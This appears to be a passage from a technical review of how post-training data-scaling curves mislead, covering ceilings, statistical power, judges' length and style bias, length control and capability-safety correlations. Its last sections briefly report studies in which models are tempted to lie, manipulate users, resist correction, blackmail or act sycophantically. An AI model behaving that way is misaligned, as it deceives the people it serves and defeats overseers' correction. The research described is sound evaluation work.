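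When a model learns to imitate its training responses, its curve levels off at the average grade those responses would get, which may be anywhere on the scale. If that average is 4.2 out of 6, the curve should flatten near 4.2, well below the maximum. If the test instead compares the model's responses directly with responses by the same writer, perfect imitation gives a win rate of 50%.

"At best" is too strong, however. Suppose an author gets a type of maths problem right 60% of the time and makes a different mistake each time they get it wrong. A model that has learned this pattern and always gives its most likely answer will almost always be right. The ceiling applies to the average quality of responses sampled from the model, and choosing among those responses can give better results.

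Unlike the other three ceilings, a ceiling set by the teacher means the model has stopped improving. The nearly flat curve from the weak maths teacher is an example. But better responses or reinforcement learning might still help a lot. Researchers can check for this ceiling by grading the training responses with the same grader they use for the model. If the tuned model already matches the responses' average score, more responses from the same teacher probably won't help.

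### Win rates near 100%

Win rates compress improvement near the top even when the judge makes no mistakes. The standard logistic model of paired comparison gives each model a strength. If d is the difference between two models' strengths, the stronger one wins with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−d)).

Here d is measured in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the ratio of wins to losses. A 50% win rate gives d = 0, and a 90% win rate, or nine wins for every loss, gives d = 2.2.

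Suppose every doubling of the data adds 0.3 to d. One doubling then raises a 50% win rate to 57.4%, but a 90% win rate only to 92.4%. The table follows one model that has a 50% win rate at 1,000 examples.

| Examples | Log-odds | Win rate | Gain from the next doubling |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 0 | 50.0% | 7.4 points |
| 4,000 | 0.6 | 64.6% | 6.5 points |
| 16,000 | 1.2 | 76.9% | 4.9 points |
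| 64,000 | 1.8 | 85.8% | 3.3 points |
| 256,000 | 2.4 | 91.7% | 2.0 points |

A plot of these win rates appears to approach saturation, although the model's strength rises by the same amount with every doubling. A judge that errs at random 10% of the time would flatten the curve further, making the rise from 90% to 92.4% appear as a rise from 82% to about 84%.

Plotting log-odds instead of percentages would restore the straight line, but not the lost precision. Detecting a gain of 0.3 in log-odds takes about 2.8 times as many comparisons at a 90% win rate as at 50%, because there are so few losses to count. It is better to use a stronger opponent that the model beats about half the time.

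### Differences too small to detect

A curve can also look flat because each point is too uncertain. Suppose that researchers judge two models on 300 independent comparisons each, and that both have a win rate near 50%. The standard error of the difference is

√(0.5 × 0.5/300 + 0.5 × 0.5/300) ≈ 4.1 percentage points.

A difference must be at least 1.96 times its standard error, or about 8 points here, to be significant at the usual 95% level. If the true gain is 2 points per doubling, the expected difference reaches 8 points after about four doublings, or with 16 times as much data. Zhou and colleagues' data-quantity curve covered exactly a 16-fold range, but it used repeated grades rather than win rates, so the 8-point threshold doesn't apply to it directly.

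Even after four doublings, the observed difference would exceed the threshold only about half the time, because random variation is as likely to lower it as to raise it. Researchers often plan for an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, the standard that *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing models, uses in its power calculations. Detecting a 2-point gain with that probability would take about 9,800 comparisons per model.

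Using every point on the curve also helps. Suppose researchers test six dataset sizes, each double the last, with 300 comparisons per size. Results from neighbouring sizes would be impossible to tell apart, but a straight line through all six would have a slope of about 2 points per doubling, nearly three times its standard error. Researchers who tested only whether each doubling brought a significant gain could therefore miss a clear trend.

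Scoring the same prompts for both models makes the comparison more precise, because a hard set of prompts lowers both scores and much of the effect cancels out. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the variance of a paired difference as

(Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B)) / n,

where A and B are the two models' scores on a prompt and n is the number of prompts. The covariance is positive when the models tend to succeed on the same prompts. If the correlation is 0.5, the 8-point threshold in the example falls to 5.7.

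Researchers can detect even smaller differences between models by sampling several answers to each prompt and averaging the scores. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, illustrates this with HumanEval, a programming test of 164 questions. For a difference to be distinguishable from noise, a typical pair of models must differ by about 11 points in an unpaired comparison and 8 in a paired one, but only 2 to 4 when researchers both pair and average.

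Wang also points out that repeating a test on the same questions doesn't reveal the error that comes from the choice of questions. A model that always gives the same answers will get the same score every time, but it might score differently on another set of equally good questions. A smooth training curve therefore doesn't prove that the score is precise. In Wang's comparisons, however, variation between a model's own answers is usually the larger source of error.

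Related questions have the opposite effect to pairing. Several questions about one passage give less information than the same number of independent questions, and Miller found that allowing for this tripled the standard error on one reading test. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) looked at nine pairs of similarly ranked models on MMLU-Pro, a broad knowledge and reasoning test. Grouping the questions by subject typically multiplied the number of questions needed by 1.9, but for one pair it did so by over 30.

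### Real limits and movable ones

Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, studied how high post-training can raise a base model's test scores. They collected scores for thousands of post-trained models released between 2022 and 2026. For each of six tests, they fitted an S-shaped curve to the 98th percentile of scores at each level of pretraining compute, then checked how often later models scored above the curve.

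The boundary was stable on four tests covering knowledge and several kinds of reasoning. The share of later models that stayed below it was within two percentage points of the expected share. On MATH Level 5, a set of hard competition problems, the boundary kept rising.

A stable boundary is reasonable evidence of a real limit. It did not move much over the period, even though developers changed their post-training methods. Base models with more compute scored higher on the same tests, so scores had not reached the tests' ceiling. In maths the boundary did move, which suggests that some earlier plateaus reflected the methods of the time.

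Zhang and colleagues also estimated the best attainable scores for models with 13 billion parameters. Between the earliest and latest models in their data, the estimate rose from 3% to 94% on MATH Level 5 and from 15% to 52% on MMLU-Pro. A new curve for a model of this size might now flatten on MATH Level 5 because few problems are left to solve, whereas MMLU-Pro still has room for higher scores, since larger models do better on it.

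Post-training probably doesn't account for all of these rises. The MMLU-Pro boundary barely moved at fixed compute, so much of the increase at fixed size presumably came from longer pretraining. Longer pretraining could also explain part of the maths increase. The study's horizontal axis is pretraining compute, so it shows roughly how high a post-training curve could go, but not how many examples that would take.

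Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, estimate the final level of a single training run separately from how fast the run approaches it. They fit the average pass rate on held-out maths problems with a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B).

C is the compute used, R₀ is the starting pass rate and A is the final level. C_mid is the compute at which the run has made half its total gain, and B controls how steep the rise is.

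In the largest run on an 8-billion-parameter model, a fit to the data up to 50,000 GPU-hours predicted a final level of 64.5%. The run continued to 100,000 GPU-hours and levelled off near 65%. A power law fitted to the same early data predicted 100%. Three repeated runs of a smaller experiment suggested a margin of error of about two points for A, the predicted final level.

Separating A from speed can change which method looks better. Their standard recipe had a final level of 61% and a C_mid of about 2,500 GPU-hours. A version that allowed longer answers had a final level of 64.5% but a C_mid of about 11,300 GPU-hours. According to the formula, the standard run would have made 90% of its total gain by 8,000 GPU-hours, and the longer-answer run only 34%. Anyone who compared them at that point would probably have chosen the standard recipe, despite its lower final level.

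The final level, A, depends on more than the base model. With an earlier recipe, more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised A from 52% to 61%. A larger model reached 71%, so the test didn't limit the 8-billion-parameter model to 61%. A sigmoid fit estimates where a curve will flatten but doesn't identify the cause, and a noisy grader would lower A just as a real limit would. Khatri and colleagues measured compute, mostly from repeated passes over the same prompts, so their results may not apply to curves that add new examples.

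The estimate of A is also unreliable before the curve has started to bend, because a sigmoid fit always produces a final level, even when the data contain little evidence of one. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, trained two copies of a Qwen model with reinforcement learning, one on maths and the other on maths and code. They fitted the first 200 steps of each run with a sigmoid and with a formula in which each doubling of compute adds the same amount. The two fits were often nearly identical. When they extended both runs to 350 steps, the maths run stayed closer to the steady rise, while the maths-and-code run levelled off as the sigmoid predicted.

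### Checking a curve for headroom

Four checks can help a reader decide whether a flat curve reflects the model or the evaluation.

- *Does a stronger model score higher?* If a model known to be better gets a clearly higher score from the same test and grader, the test had room for improvement. If it gets the same score, the plateau is weak evidence. Researchers without a stronger model can sometimes give their own model extra help. In *Correcting or Continuing?* (2026), a model already solved 89.6% of a sample of its training problems, and the reference solutions offered only about two more points of headroom.

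- *Is the curve still flat on harder items?* The best items are ones that the model tuned on the least data usually fails and a stronger model can solve, since items that every model fails also produce a flat line. Researchers should choose them using separate test runs, because a model tends to do better on a second attempt at questions it happened to get wrong. Wang warns that difficulty doesn't make up for having too few questions.

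- *Is it flat in log-odds or loss?* Log-odds remove the compression near 100%, but a noisy grader that caps scores at 90% will flatten a log-odds curve too, so any correction for grader errors has to come first. Loss on new example responses can reveal improvements too small to change a right-or-wrong score. It has a floor, however, because some wording is unpredictable, and it rewards resemblance to the author even where a different answer would be better.

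- *How large a gain do the confidence intervals allow?* "No significant difference" is not enough to establish a plateau. An estimated gain of 1 point per doubling, with an interval from −7 to 9, is compatible with rapid improvement. An estimate of 0.2 points with an interval from −0.5 to 0.9 rules out a gain of even 1 point on that test.

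## Judges that prefer length and style

A score with plenty of headroom can still mislead if the judge rewards something other than quality. Many human and language-model judges prefer responses that are longer or have headings, bold type and lists. Post-training changes length and formatting, often within the first few hundred examples, so a data-scaling curve based on a judge's verdicts mixes changes in style with changes in substance.

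### Bias and noise

A judge's systematic preference for length or style can create an apparent gain where there is none, whereas random grading errors only shrink real gains. The preference doesn't average out, so more comparisons only narrow the confidence interval around the wrong number.

Repeating each judgment doesn't expose a bias either. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 language models as judges and showed them each pair of responses in both orders, so an unbiased judge would choose each position equally often. Qwen 3 8B, a small open model, gave almost identical verdicts each time it repeated the test, with a reliability of 0.992 out of 1, but it chose one position about 69% of the time.

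To see what a preference for style does to a curve, suppose that the log-odds of a win are

a × substance + b × style,

where substance and style are the model's advantages over a fixed opponent. The model's substance improves steadily, from −1 at 100 examples to 0.5 at 100,000. Its style starts at −1 and matches the opponent's by 1,000 examples. A careful judge has a = 1 and b = 0, while a biased judge has a = 0.2 and b = 2.

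| Examples | Win rate, careful judge | Win rate, biased judge |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 27% | 10% |
| 1,000 | 38% | 48% |
| 10,000 | 50% | 50% |
| 100,000 | 62% | 52% |

With the biased judge, the curve rises steeply and then appears to plateau, although the model is improving as fast as before. The data-quantity curve in *LIMA* could be the flat part of such a curve, since the model may have learned the style before the first point, at 2,000 examples. The published grades can't confirm this because they don't separate style from substance.

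A judge's bias toward longer responses can make a win-rate curve rise when only length has changed. If a model's responses stay equal in substance to its opponent's, but each tenfold increase in data lengthens them enough to add 0.4 to the log-odds of winning, three such increases raise the win rate from 50% to 60%, 69% and then 77%. The curve can also fall if the model learns to give better but shorter answers.

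### When the judge prefers the wrong answer

Raghavendra and colleagues found a case in which a judge preferred the model that gave fewer correct answers. They tuned one copy of Llama 3 8B on the 1,000 general examples from *LIMA* and another on 1,000 grade-school maths examples. They tested both on GSM8K and had GPT-4o compare their responses, using the judging prompt from *LIMA*.

| | Tuned on *LIMA* data | Tuned on maths |
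| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct answers | 14.7% | 46.5% |
| GPT-4o's preference | 84.4% | 0.24% |

The maths-tuned model answered 46.5% of the questions correctly and the other model 14.7%, so the maths-tuned model alone was right on at least 31.8%. Yet it won almost none of the comparisons, and GPT-4o chose neither response in only 14.2%. GPT-4o therefore preferred a wrong answer to a right one on at least 16% of the questions.

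Raghavendra and colleagues attribute this to style. The model tuned on *LIMA* data answers like a chatbot, whereas the maths-tuned model writes only a chain of sub-questions and answers, followed by a delimiter and the final number. Their explanation is plausible, but they didn't rewrite the same solutions in both styles, so the experiment can't show whether length, tone or the odd layout mattered most.

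The judge did better on multihop questions. The task-tuned model answered 36% correctly, compared with 21% for the model tuned on *LIMA* data, and GPT-4o preferred the task-tuned model by 57% to 20%. A judge can therefore favor the more accurate model on one task and the less accurate model on another, and the win rate alone doesn't show which it favored.

A judge can choose a wrong answer because it missed the mistake or because it gave more weight to something else. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, call the first judgment error and the second judgment bias. Their benchmark starts with pairs of responses that people have ranked and adds an irrelevant feature, such as extra length or attractive formatting. It measures bias only on pairs that the judge ranked correctly before the change, to separate bias from error. A more capable judge should miss fewer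 mistakes, but its preference for long answers may not shrink.

### How much an error costs

Feuer and colleagues studied what influences a judge's verdict on Arena-Hard-Auto, a set of 500 questions. The judge is a language model that compares each response with a baseline response from GPT-4. The researchers changed its instructions so that it rated completeness, conciseness, style, safety and correctness separately, in addition to giving an overall preference.

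Across four judges, a model's style score had an average correlation of 0.999 with its overall score. The correlation was 0.96 for completeness, 0.88 for correctness, 0.73 for safety and 0.11 for conciseness. These figures don't prove that style determined the verdicts, because a judge that has already decided which response is better may then rate its style more highly.

Editing the responses gives better evidence because it changes one thing at a time. Feuer and colleagues made four altered sets of their top-scoring model's responses. For one set, they changed an important fact in each response themselves, for example by turning "always" into "never". They had a language model make the other three, with instructions not to change or remove any factual claims.

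| Change to every response | Share of the score lost |
| --- | --- |
| Repetitive, bland wording | 8% |
| One important fact made wrong | 13% |
| Compressed as far as possible | 63% |
| Sarcastic tone | 96% |

The concise versions may have lost useful explanation along with the padding, so some of the 63% could be deserved. The penalty for errors may be small because the judge, GPT-4o mini, missed some of them or because it gave them little weight. Either way, learning to avoid one serious mistake per answer would barely raise a model's score on this benchmark, while learning to write longer answers could raise it a lot.

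Preference tuning had much the same effect. The table gives the scores of Feuer and colleagues' three SFT models before and after DPO.

| Training | Judged score | World knowledge | Instruction following | Safety |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tulu | 4.3 | 25.5 | 43.8 | 50.6 |
| Tulu + DPO | 12.4 | 24.5 | 44.5 | 51.0 |
| UltraChat | 9.2 | 23.2 | 41.4 | 47.9 |
| UltraChat + DPO | 13.8 | 21.4 | 39.4 | 48.5 |
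| Magpie | 18.0 | 23.6 | 36.6 | 43.9 |
| Magpie + DPO | 40.8 | 21.8 | 38.5 | 48.9 |

The Magpie model's judged score more than doubled while its world knowledge score fell by 1.8 points. Its safety score rose by 5 points, so the tuning changed more than style. But after DPO, the judge still scored it far above the Tulu model, which did better on all three benchmarks with known answers.

Some of the judged improvement may be real, because Arena-Hard-Auto consists of open-ended questions, and benchmarks with fixed answers barely measure whether an explanation is clear or a letter has the right tone. But the judge penalized factual errors so lightly that a jump of 22.8 points is poor evidence of a comparable improvement in substance. This leniency may also help explain why Feuer and colleagues found that scores rose with dataset size on their other tests but not on the judged one.

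### Are current judges still biased?

Most of the judges in those experiments date from 2023 and 2024. Two 2026 studies tested newer judges and reached very different conclusions about length.

Norman and colleagues tested 21 judges, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, on MT-Bench. For every judge, the correlation between its verdicts and the difference in length between the two responses was below 0.011. They conclude that sensitivity to length has fallen substantially since 2023, and recommend that researchers emphasize it less when they validate judges with standard pairwise instructions.

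*Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) used pairs in which one response was an expanded version of the other, about 2.8 times as long, and a fair judge should have called a tie. The bias score is the share of verdicts for the longer response minus the share for the shorter one. A separate set paired responses with identical content, one in plain prose and the other formatted with markdown (markup for headings, lists and bold type).

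| Judge | Preference for the longer response | Preference for markdown |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.72 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.68 |

The length test used 50 pairs, so the standard error of a score is up to 0.14. The preferences of Llama and Gemini 2.5 Pro are clearly real, while those of GPT-4o and Claude are indistinguishable from zero. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored higher on both biases than the cheaper Flash, so greater capability didn't help here.

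All five of these judges were also among the 21 that Norman and colleagues tested, so newer models can't explain the disagreement. Llama 3.3 70B's length correlation was 0.001 in that study. The disagreement more likely comes from the kinds of response pairs each study compared. Ordinary pairs differ in quality as well as length, so a judge biased toward padding can show no correlation if the longer responses happen to be slightly worse, and an unbiased judge can show a positive correlation if they are better. Pairs with the same content remove that problem, although artificial padding may be unlike what post-training produces.

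Norman and colleagues also caution that they used only one set of judging instructions and turned off reasoning in models that normally reason before answering. Their result is encouraging for one common set-up, but it doesn't show that length bias has gone.

The preference for markdown may be the bigger problem for data-scaling curves, because layout is among the first things that tuning changes. The preference could also be reasonable, since headings and lists often make a response easier to read. To check this, Soumik asked two people to judge 30 of the pairs. They chose markdown 57% of the time on average. GPT-4o chose it 53% of the time, and the other four judges chose it between 73% and 97% of the time. The check was small, but the gap is large for most of the judges.

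### Taking length out of a win rate

Human judges have the same problem. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes a ranking based on users' choices between two responses during their own conversations. Responses won 20% of the time when they were 2,000 tokens shorter than the alternative and 67% of the time when they were 2,000 tokens longer. Users also tended to prefer responses that took longer to load, perhaps because they saw the wait as a sign of careful thought.

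Researchers therefore try to estimate how a comparison would have gone if the two responses had been equally long. They usually use logistic regression, which models the log-odds of winning as a sum of separate effects.

1. *Record length with each verdict.* A model tuned on 10,000 examples answers 500 prompts. Its response is longer than the opponent's on 400 of them and shorter on 100. It wins 77% of the comparisons where it is longer and 31% of those where it is shorter, for an overall win rate of 67.8%.
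2. *Write down the model.* Let log-odds = θ + φx, where x is 1 if the response is longer and −1 if it is shorter. θ stands for the model's strength and φ for the effect of length.
3. *Fit it.* A win rate of 77% is 1.21 in log-odds and 31% is −0.80. So θ + φ = 1.21 and θ − φ = −0.80, which gives θ ≈ 0.20 and φ ≈ 1.0.
4. *Set the length effect to zero.* With x = 0, the log-odds are 0.20 and the length-controlled win rate is 55%.

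Suppose a version of the model tuned on only 1,000 examples had the same win rates of 77% and 31%, but wrote the longer response on just half of the prompts. Its overall win rate would be 54%. The raw curve would rise from 54% to 68% between the two versions, while the length-controlled curve would stay at 55%. The extra 9,000 examples would only have made the model write the longer response more often.

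Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, applied this method to AlpacaEval, a benchmark in which GPT-4 Turbo compares a model's responses to 805 instructions with its own. Their formula for the log-odds is

θ + φ · tanh(ΔL/s) + ψγ,

where ΔL is the difference in length and s is its standard deviation. The tanh function levels off, so that being enormously longer counts for little more than being much longer. In the last term, γ is the difficulty of the instruction for the opponent and ψ is how strongly the model's results depend on it. After fitting the formula, they delete the length term, work out the win probability for each instruction and average the results.

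GPT-4 Turbo's raw win rate against its own standard responses was 22.9% when one line of the prompt asked it to be concise and 64.3% when that line asked for detail. Length control narrowed the range to between 41.9% and 51.6%. It also raised the benchmark's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by people's votes, from 0.94 to 0.98. That suggests closer agreement with people, but those voters also favour longer responses.

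A developer could exploit a length control by truncating the model's responses wherever it was doing badly. The regression would then attribute the losses to the short length and raise the model's score to compensate. Dubois and colleagues guard against this with a mild penalty on large values of the length coefficient φ, so that the regression attributes poor results to the model first.

Chatbot Arena's own style control adjusts the whole ranking at once. The ordinary ranking estimates the models' strengths from the votes by logistic regression. In *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang add four features to that regression: response length and the numbers of headers, bold elements and lists. For each feature, they divide the difference between the two responses' values by the sum of those values. A 20-token difference in length therefore scores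 0.02 when the responses have 520 and 500 tokens, but 0.33 when they have 40 and 20.

Length was the dominant style factor, and the markdown features had much smaller effects. After the adjustment, GPT-4o mini and Grok-2 mini fell below most frontier models of the time, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose substantially. In Scale AI's report, a similar control for length moved Gemini 2.5 Pro from first place to fourth, and a control for markdown moved OpenAI's o3, which often answered in plain text, from ninth to fifth.

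These controls remove only the features that researchers think to include. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* later added controls for emoji count and emotional tone, after newer models had become more expressive. A model tuned on more data might learn some other habit that voters like, such as opening with a compliment, which would still raise a curve controlled for length and markdown.

### When longer answers are better

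The main objection to length control is that longer responses often contain more useful information. Suppose extra training examples teach a model to mention dangerous drug interactions when someone asks about a medicine. These warnings make its responses both longer and better. Length control could remove some of the credit for that improvement, so the curve might look flat even though the model had learned something important.

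Li and colleagues acknowledge this problem. In their example, a response works through a reasoning question step by step, which could improve the answer as well as lengthen it. Their regression estimates the effect of length partly from questions on which a model wrote more than usual compared with its opponent. The model may have had more to say on those questions, so the votes alone can't show whether voters preferred the length or the extra content.

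An experiment that deliberately varies length can better estimate its effect on scores. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) reports scores on HealthBench, which grades medical answers against a list of criteria. Longer answers have more chances to meet those criteria, so OpenAI ran several models at different verbosity settings to estimate how much length alone adds. It now subtracts 2.99 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000 and adds points at the same rate for shorter answers.

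| HealthBench | Mean length (characters) | Raw score | Adjusted score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.5 Instant | 1,922 | 50.9 | 51.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1,514 | 52.1 | 55.0 |

The raw scores show a gain of only 1.2 points, compared with 3.6 after the adjustment. The grader's preference for length hid part of the improvement, rather than inflating it as is usually feared, because the newer model had become more concise. The adjustment is imperfect because a model told to write more will usually add some useful information too, and OpenAI accepts that longer answers can be better for this reason.

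Soumik tested whether judges can tell useful length from padding. In 25 pairs, one response was complete and the other was the same response cut short. All five judges, including those that did not favor padding, chose the complete version between 88% and 100% of the time. A judge can therefore reward completeness without rewarding length itself.

Plotting both raw and length-controlled scores helps show whether length explains a rising data-scaling curve. If both scores keep rising, length alone probably doesn't explain the improvement. If only the raw score rises, someone has to read the responses to find out what the extra words add.

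### Preference models trained on 15 million pairs

Judges are themselves trained, and some are preference models, also called reward models, of the kind used in RLHF. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) plotted data-scaling curves for preference models on an unusually large scale in *WorldPM*. These curves measure how well a model recognizes good responses, not how well an assistant writes them.

They collected about 15 million pairs of answers from Stack Exchange, where users' votes indicate which answer is better, and trained Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 7 and 72 billion parameters on them. The loss for each pair is

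−log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected),

where r is the score that the model gives a response and σ is the logistic function. The loss is low when the model gives the preferred response a much higher score. Wang and colleagues measured it on 12 test sets of three kinds, and the results were strikingly different.

- On *adversarial* tests, where the worse response reads well but contains an error or misses the point, the loss fell as a power law at every model size.
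- On *objective* tests, such as maths and coding questions with known answers, it fell consistently for the 72-billion-parameter model. The 7-billion-parameter model improved on some tests and got worse on others, and the smallest model didn't improve on any.
- On *subjective* tests, where people or GPT-4 had chosen the response they liked better, it soon stopped falling or even rose, at every size.

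Tests other than the subjective ones show that the same models were still learning to recognize errors. A researcher who had only the subjective tests would have concluded that preference learning saturates early.

Wang and colleagues suspected that style was behind the flat curves, and adapted Chatbot Arena's style control to test this. They combined the model's scores with the style features in the formula

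R = αD + β·Z,

where D is the difference between the model's scores for the two responses and Z contains the differences in length, lists, headers and bold type. They chose α and β to predict the labels as well as possible, then compared the loss with and without the style term. If adding style lowers the loss, the labels depend on style in a way that the model's own scores don't capture.

Style made little difference for labels from trained annotators who followed detailed guidelines. It made a large difference for Chatbot Arena's votes and GPT-4's labels, and the difference grew with more training and larger models. The preference models came to rely less on style than those votes and labels did, so the test increasingly penalized them.

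That explains only part of the result. With style controlled, the largest model did better than the 7-billion-parameter one, except on GPT-4's labels, where it did slightly worse. But additional training pairs still didn't help, which Wang and colleagues call "an open question". They suspect a conflict over some other preference that they didn't measure. Disagreement among the annotators limits how low the loss can go, but the larger model's better results suggest that the smaller one hadn't reached that limit.

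The preference models also learned style before substance. Early in training, the model was right on 82% of held-out pairs in which the better answer was longer, but on only 57% of pairs in which it was shorter. Accuracy on the first group then stayed roughly stable, while accuracy on the second rose slowly with each increase in data. A developer who trained an assistant against an early version of this model would have rewarded length far more than Stack Exchange's users did.

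Finally, Wang and colleagues used the preference models to choose an assistant's responses. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct wrote 256 responses to each prompt, and a language-model judge graded the one the preference model scored highest, on AlpacaEval or Arena-Hard. With more training, the preference models picked shorter responses. Arena-Hard's judge is instructed to value conciseness, while AlpacaEval's is asked only which output people would prefer, and AlpacaEval's raw scores closely followed length. For the 72-billion-parameter preference model, AlpacaEval results were best after 600,000 training pairs, while Arena-Hard results kept improving until 10 million. The benchmarks also use different prompts, so length may not account for the whole gap. Still, with the same preference model and training data, the apparent saturation point differed by a factor of 17 between the two benchmarks.

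## Separating capability gains from alignment gains

Even a score that ignores length and style can mix gains in capability with gains in alignment. Extra tuning data can make a model more capable, and many alignment tests reward capability. If 10,000 more examples teach a model to read contracts carefully, it will make fewer false statements about contracts and its truthfulness score will rise, even though it may be no more inclined to tell the truth than before.

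### World knowledge counted as honesty

Feuer and colleagues found that alignment improves with the size of the SFT dataset, but the finding depends on how they define alignment. They count one model as more honest than another if and only if it scores significantly higher on tests of world knowledge. They judge helpfulness by instruction-following tests and harmlessness by safety tests, and consider a model better aligned if it wins on all three. They accept that there is more to honesty than world knowledge, but defend the measure by arguing that a model can't tell the truth without knowing the truth.

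A model needs knowledge to tell the truth, but a knowledgeable model can still lie. The world-knowledge tests used here to measure honesty include programming, competition maths and graduate-level science, so a model can score as more honest by getting better at maths. Preference tuning lowered the world-knowledge scores of all three SFT models. By this definition each model became less honest, although the results give no evidence that any of them became more willing to deceive.

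The claim that more data improves alignment has much less support if alignment includes only propensities, meaning what a model tends to do. World knowledge isn't a propensity, and much of instruction following probably isn't either, since a model that writes five paragraphs instead of four has more likely miscounted than disobeyed. The remaining support comes from the safety scores, which rose with dataset size but less steeply than the others.

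Even the safety scores mix capability with alignment. Of the roughly 129,000 safety questions, 45% come from BBQ, a test of social stereotypes in which one set of questions only requires reading a passage correctly. Another 3% come from WMDP, where a model scores higher if it doesn't know facts that would help someone build a weapon. A model that learns more biology can therefore score as more honest and less harmless at the same time. The published curve pools these questions with tests of refusals and jailbreaks (prompts meant to get around refusals), so it doesn't show how much any propensity improved.

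### Correlating safety tests with capability

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, developed a way to check how closely a safety test tracks ability. The title is their word for presenting capability gains as progress on safety. Their method has three steps:

1. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability tests, in areas such as maths, common sense and medicine, and rescaled each test to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1.
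2. They found the first principal component, which is the weighted sum of the tests along which the models differ most. A model's value on it is its capability score. This single number captured 70.8% of the variance in the results. It ran from −7.56 for a Qwen model with half a billion parameters to 4.85 for Mixtral 8x22B.
3. They scored the same models on each safety test, with higher always meaning safer, and calculated the Spearman correlation with the capability scores. This correlation compares rankings, and runs from −1 for opposite orders to 1 for identical ones.

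The capability tests correlate with one another at about 0.68 on average. If a safety test correlates with the capability score at about that level, it ranks models much as another capability test would. Ren and colleagues treat correlations below 0.4 as low.

| Test | What earns a high score | Correlation with capability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
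| TruthfulQA | Choosing the truth over a common misconception | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Pleasing a judge in conversation | 0.79 |
| BBQ, clear passages | Reading the answer from the text | 0.77 |
| Chatbot Arena | Winning users' votes | 0.62 |
| Calibration error | Confidence that matches accuracy | 0.20 |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resisting them | −0.31 |
| BBQ, ambiguous passages | Not falling back on a stereotype | −0.37 |
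| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harmful or power-seeking play in text games | −0.50 |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |
| WMDP | Not knowing facts useful for weapons | −0.81 to −0.88 |

Dong and colleagues used MT-Bench, which is near the top of the table, to plot their curve for general ability. A rise or plateau in MT-Bench scores is mostly evidence about competence.

ETHICS tests whether a model recognises the right thing to do, while MACHIAVELLI and the sycophancy test record what it does. Ren and colleagues suggest that tests of moral knowledge tend to measure capability and that tests of propensity may not, but they warn against relying on this distinction without calculating each test's correlation with capability.

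A strong negative correlation between capability and alignment can hide progress. If tuning makes a model more capable and more capable models tend to be more sycophantic, a flat sycophancy curve may mean that the new examples offset the increase expected from greater capability.

Two measures of the same property can also behave very differently. A model is well calibrated if it is right 70% of the time when it is 70% confident. The Brier score, a common measure of this, is the average squared gap between a model's stated probabilities and what turns out to be true. Ren and colleagues split it into two parts:

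E[(a − c)²] + E[a(1 − a)],

where c is the model's confidence and a is its accuracy at that confidence. The first part is calibration error, and the second shrinks as the model becomes more accurate. Suppose one model is always 60% confident and right 60% of the time, while another is always 85% confident and right 95% of the time. The first is perfectly calibrated, but its Brier score is 0.24 and the second model's is 0.0575, where lower is better. Across chat models, the Brier score's correlation with accuracy was 0.96, while the square root of the first part alone had a correlation of only 0.20.

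With 26 models, a correlation must be at least about 0.39 in either direction to be significant at the 95% level, so the jailbreak result is compatible with no relationship. Eight of the models are versions of Qwen 1.5 and aren't independent of each other, so the effective sample is smaller than 26. The correlations of around 0.8 are large enough to avoid this objection.

### What newer models show

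Two 2026 papers support the first step of the method. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* found that one factor accounts for 75% of the variance in 156 models' scores on ten benchmarks. *One Capability or Many?* reports a first principal component that accounts for 79.4% of the variance, but notes that a principal component includes noise from individual tests as well as the ability they share. Factor analysis counts only the shared variance, so it should give a less noisy capability score.

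The correlations with safety are less stable. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) measured the capability of about 20 models released in 2024 and 2025 with two knowledge tests, MMLU and GPQA. Capability correlated at 0.60 with success in simulated retail tasks, −0.44 with avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios, and 0.08 with resisting jailbreaks. With roughly twice as many models, the two safety correlations became −0.16 and 0.34. The intervals are wide enough that both changes could be due to chance, but a developer who relied on the first results would have had good reason to think that capability makes blackmail more likely.

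Propensity test results are sometimes confounded with capability too. *Pressure Reveals Character* (Petrova and Burden, 2026) tested 24 models on 904 scenarios designed to tempt them into lying, manipulating users, resisting correction and other bad behaviour. A single factor explained 60% of the variance across 37 behaviours. For the 19 models with a published capability index, that factor correlated with capability at 0.72, so the two share about half their variance. In contrast, *PropensityBench* (2025) found a correlation of only about 0.10 between safe choices and a popular ranking of general ability.

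A correlation like Petrova and Burden's could arise without capability improving behaviour, because the companies with the most capable models may also do the most alignment training. In Petrova and Burden's tests, closed models averaged 4.05 out of 5 and open models 3.41, which they suggest is probably because the large companies invest more in alignment.

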